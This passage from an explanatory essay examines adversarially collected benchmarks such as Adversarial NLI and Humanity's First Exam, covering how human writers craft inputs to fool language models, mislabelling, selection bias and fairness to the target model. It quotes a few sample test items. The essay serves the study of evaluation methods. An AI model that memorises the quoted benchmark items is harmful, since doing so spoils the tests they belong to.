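2. The model labels the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
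3. If the model gives the target label, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model gives a different label, the writer explains what may have misled it.
4. Two other people check the label of each pair that fooled the model. A third settles disagreements, and the researchers discard pairs that remain in dispute.

One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer's hypothesis was "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field". The model answered "neutral", but both checkers confirmed that the correct label was "entailment".

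After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new items and started again. The first target was BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The later targets were RoBERTa models. The system picked one of several versions at random each time so that writers could not exploit one model's quirks. The first two rounds used passages from Wikipedia, and the third added news, fiction, speech and instructions.

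The percentages in the next table are shares of all the hypotheses that people wrote.

| Round | Target | Training items | Test items | Model's answer differed from the writer's label | Checkers also confirmed the label | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 | 1,000 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 45,460 | 1,000 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 100,459 | 1,200 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

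The models became harder to fool. The writers' success rate rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of passage, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell to 6.9%. The writers also relied less on numbers and quantities, which featured in 38% of the first round's items and 10% of the third's, based on samples of 500 items per round.

The training items include hypotheses that did not fool the model, but the test items are all confirmed model errors. The next table shows accuracy on each round's test items and on the ordinary SNLI test. Guessing would score 33%.

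| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (target in round 1) | Older datasets | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% |
| RoBERTa (target in round 2) | Older datasets, round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| RoBERTa (target in round 3) | Older datasets, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 92.9% |
| BERT | All | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 90.4% |
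| RoBERTa | All | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% |

BERT scored 0% in round 1 by design, because the test contains only items that this model got wrong. Even after training on all three rounds, RoBERTa did little better on rounds 2 and 3 than a version that saw only the hypotheses, which scored 46.3% and 42.8% respectively.

Those scores date from 2019, but the third round was still difficult for much larger models. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that even the largest of six open models, Llama 3.1 405B, did not exceed 70%. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six smaller open models, including versions of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The models' F1 scores, averaged over the three labels, ranged from 45.5 to 61.5 without worked examples in the prompt and reached at most 66.8 with them. Neither study tested the leading commercial models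 of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

### Everything rests on the label

An item in Adversarial NLI is valid if the writer's label is correct and the model's answer is wrong. It doesn't have to resemble another text or preserve that text's meaning.

Judging from the table, the checkers failed to confirm 38% of the apparent successes in the first round and 51% in each later round. AdvGLUE, which filtered the output of automatic attacks, discarded an even larger share.

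Selecting examples where a model's answer differs from the writer's label increases the share of mislabelled examples, and the increase is larger for better models. Suppose that writers mislabel 50 of every 1,000 hypotheses. A model that is right 90% of the time will differ from the writer on 95 of the 950 correctly labelled hypotheses and on at least 45 of the mislabelled ones, so about a third of its apparent errors are the writers' mistakes. If the model is right 99% of the time, the numbers are about 10 and 50, and that share rises to about five in six.

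Ambiguous items accumulate in the same way. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used models to filter easy items out of SNLI and MultiNLI. The stronger the model they used, the less the original annotators had agreed about the items that remained. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI items that counted as errors for Llama 3.1 405B and found that all of them were open to interpretation. In one case, 31 of 100 people had given the same answer as the model. A test built from those 40 items would mostly measure which answer a model gives when people disagree.

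Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions, may show the effect of wrong labels. According to the Neuroscience News article *“Humanity’s Last Exam”*, its makers removed every question that a model answered correctly during testing. A question with a wrong reference answer passes this filter even if the models solve it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from the exam had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. The 99 were not a random sample, and nobody knows how many of the mistakes are due to the filter rather than to the difficulty of writing such questions.

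Checking labels independently is the obvious remedy, and it seems to have worked fairly well in Adversarial NLI. An expert who reviewed samples of 500 items flagged 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable. Bad labels at that rate cannot explain scores below 50%, though they would matter a great deal for a model that scored 95%. Some labels were also accepted even though the checkers disagreed. For example, a writer labelled "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" a contradiction of a passage that distinguishes the two kinds of weapon, but one of the three checkers called it neutral.

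Automating the check weakens this safeguard, because different language models can misread a text in the same way. *VAULT* (2025) uses a language model to write the hypotheses and keeps those whose labels three other models unanimously approve.

### Is the test fair to its target?

Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and have no errors in common. On a test made of the first model's ten errors, the first scores 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that such tests reward models for being different from the target model, even if they are no better. They consider the failure of current models "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They add that selecting questions this way can remove those that test skills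 the target model has already mastered, so a new model that lacks one of those skills may not lose marks.

Adversarial NLI shows a milder form of this unfairness. BERT, trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and the first round, scored 32.6% on the second round, while RoBERTa, the target model, scored 19.3%. But RoBERTa did much better than BERT on the first round and slightly better on SNLI.

Phang and colleagues measured the effect with automatic filtering. They used 18 models in turn to remove easy items from four datasets, then ranked all 18 on what remained. Nearly every model fell several places when its own base model did the filtering, except the weakest, which already ranked at the bottom. The order of the other models also changed depending on which model did the filtering.

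However, the selected items were also difficult for models other than the target. When Phang and colleagues filtered MultiNLI with their strongest model, no model scored above 45% on the remaining items, though most had scored 80% to 90% on the full set. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models that had not been trained on its data scored about as well as guessing, and RoBERTa scored below that. DenseNet-121's result on ImageNet-A also shows that errors can carry over to another model. Selection therefore finds weaknesses that models share, but it exaggerates the target's own. Phang and colleagues recommend testing many models rather than judging a dataset's difficulty by the target's score.

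Bowman and Dahl think adversarial writing is better used in competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid items that fool each system. Writers target each system separately, so no system is tested on items built from another's errors. The share of confirmed errors in each round of Adversarial NLI is a measure of this kind, although the change of passages in round 3 makes the rounds harder to compare.

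### What many rounds can fix

If a model keeps learning from the items that fool it, writers have to find new weaknesses, so the collection should become broader over time. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) found that training on a single round of such data improved models only on other adversarial tests. Wallace, Williams and colleagues therefore ran 20 rounds on ten passages for *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), with three separate groups of writers. One group wrote hypotheses without a model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round.

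Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses. The researchers kept a hypothesis only if all three checkers, or four out of five, agreed on its label, which left between 6,911 and 7,684 per group. Writers fooled the unchanging model at a roughly constant rate, but they fooled the updated model less often over time.

To test the models, experts wrote 1,000 items without a model in the loop. For the first four rounds, training data written without a model gave the best results. After 20 rounds, a model trained on the updated-model group's data reached 84.4% accuracy, making 26% fewer errors than one trained on data written without a model. People reached 93.2%. The updated-model data also had a more varied vocabulary and fewer hypotheses that resembled one another, contrary to the worry that adversarial collection narrows a dataset.

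The adversarial data also helped ALBERT, a different model, which scored 85.8% after training on them and 83.1% after training on data written without a model. But they brought no clear gain on two existing datasets with other passages, and each adversarial item cost about twice as much to collect.

This answers the criticism that adversarial examples are too narrow to use as training data. It is a weaker defence of using them as tests, because Wallace and colleagues deliberately measured progress on items that nobody had selected for fooling a model.

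### An exam of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that are easy for people and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one initial question and three close variants.

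An initial question qualified if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This condition is much weaker than ImageNet-A's. With 20 tries per question, many questions may have qualified because of an occasional error.

Kelly and colleagues then tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Part of this drop comes from the stricter scoring, since a model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Still, the stricter figure may be more useful to someone who wants to automate a task.

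Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. The exam is therefore better evidence of models' visual ability than of their reading ability.

The objections to selection have less force here. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%. Unless that model shares a mistake with the answer key, wrong reference answers can affect at most the other 7.6% of families. The choice of models for the initial filter could still have influenced the ranking, because two came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. But GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than all five, which could also explain its lead.

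*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a three-week public competition with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still get wrong. Nie and colleagues had earlier proposed collecting another round of examples whenever models mastered the existing ones.

### Is this just another name for a hard question?

One objection is that, without an original text, "adversarial example" may mean only a question that a model gets wrong. Figures from Adversarial NLI partly support this. In the second and third rounds, 8% to 9% of the hypotheses produced a confirmed error, close to RoBERTa's error rate of about 9% on ordinary MultiNLI items. The comparison is rough, because Adversarial NLI's passages are longer and its labels were checked differently. But it suggests that the test sets are so difficult mainly because the researchers kept only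 the failures, and less because each hypothesis was especially tricky.

One reply is that hard questions are usually hard for people too. Most readers couldn't answer the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam, whereas nearly anyone can count coffee mugs. Sung and colleagues include this difference in their standard for adversarial datasets.

Comparing model and human accuracy is informative only if the human score comes from people who had no part in selecting the items. In Adversarial NLI, an item entered the test set because the target model failed on it and the checkers agreed with its label, so the selection itself produces a gap between that model and those checkers. Wallace and colleagues avoided this on their expert-written test by using 15 people's answers per item to remove unclear items, then collecting five new answers to measure human accuracy.

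For security, it hardly matters whether an input counts as an adversarial example or a hard question, because the unconstrained attacker that Gilmer and colleagues describe can use any input that works.

Without an original to compare against, it is harder to learn why a model made an error. The writer of the goose hypothesis guessed that the word "believed" had led the model to treat the statement as uncertain, but the confirmed error doesn't show whether that guess is right. Testing it would require changing the hypothesis to "The crowd knew the name of the goose", asking people for the correct label again and checking whether the model's answer changes. The unchanged hypothesis would then be the original of a new pair.
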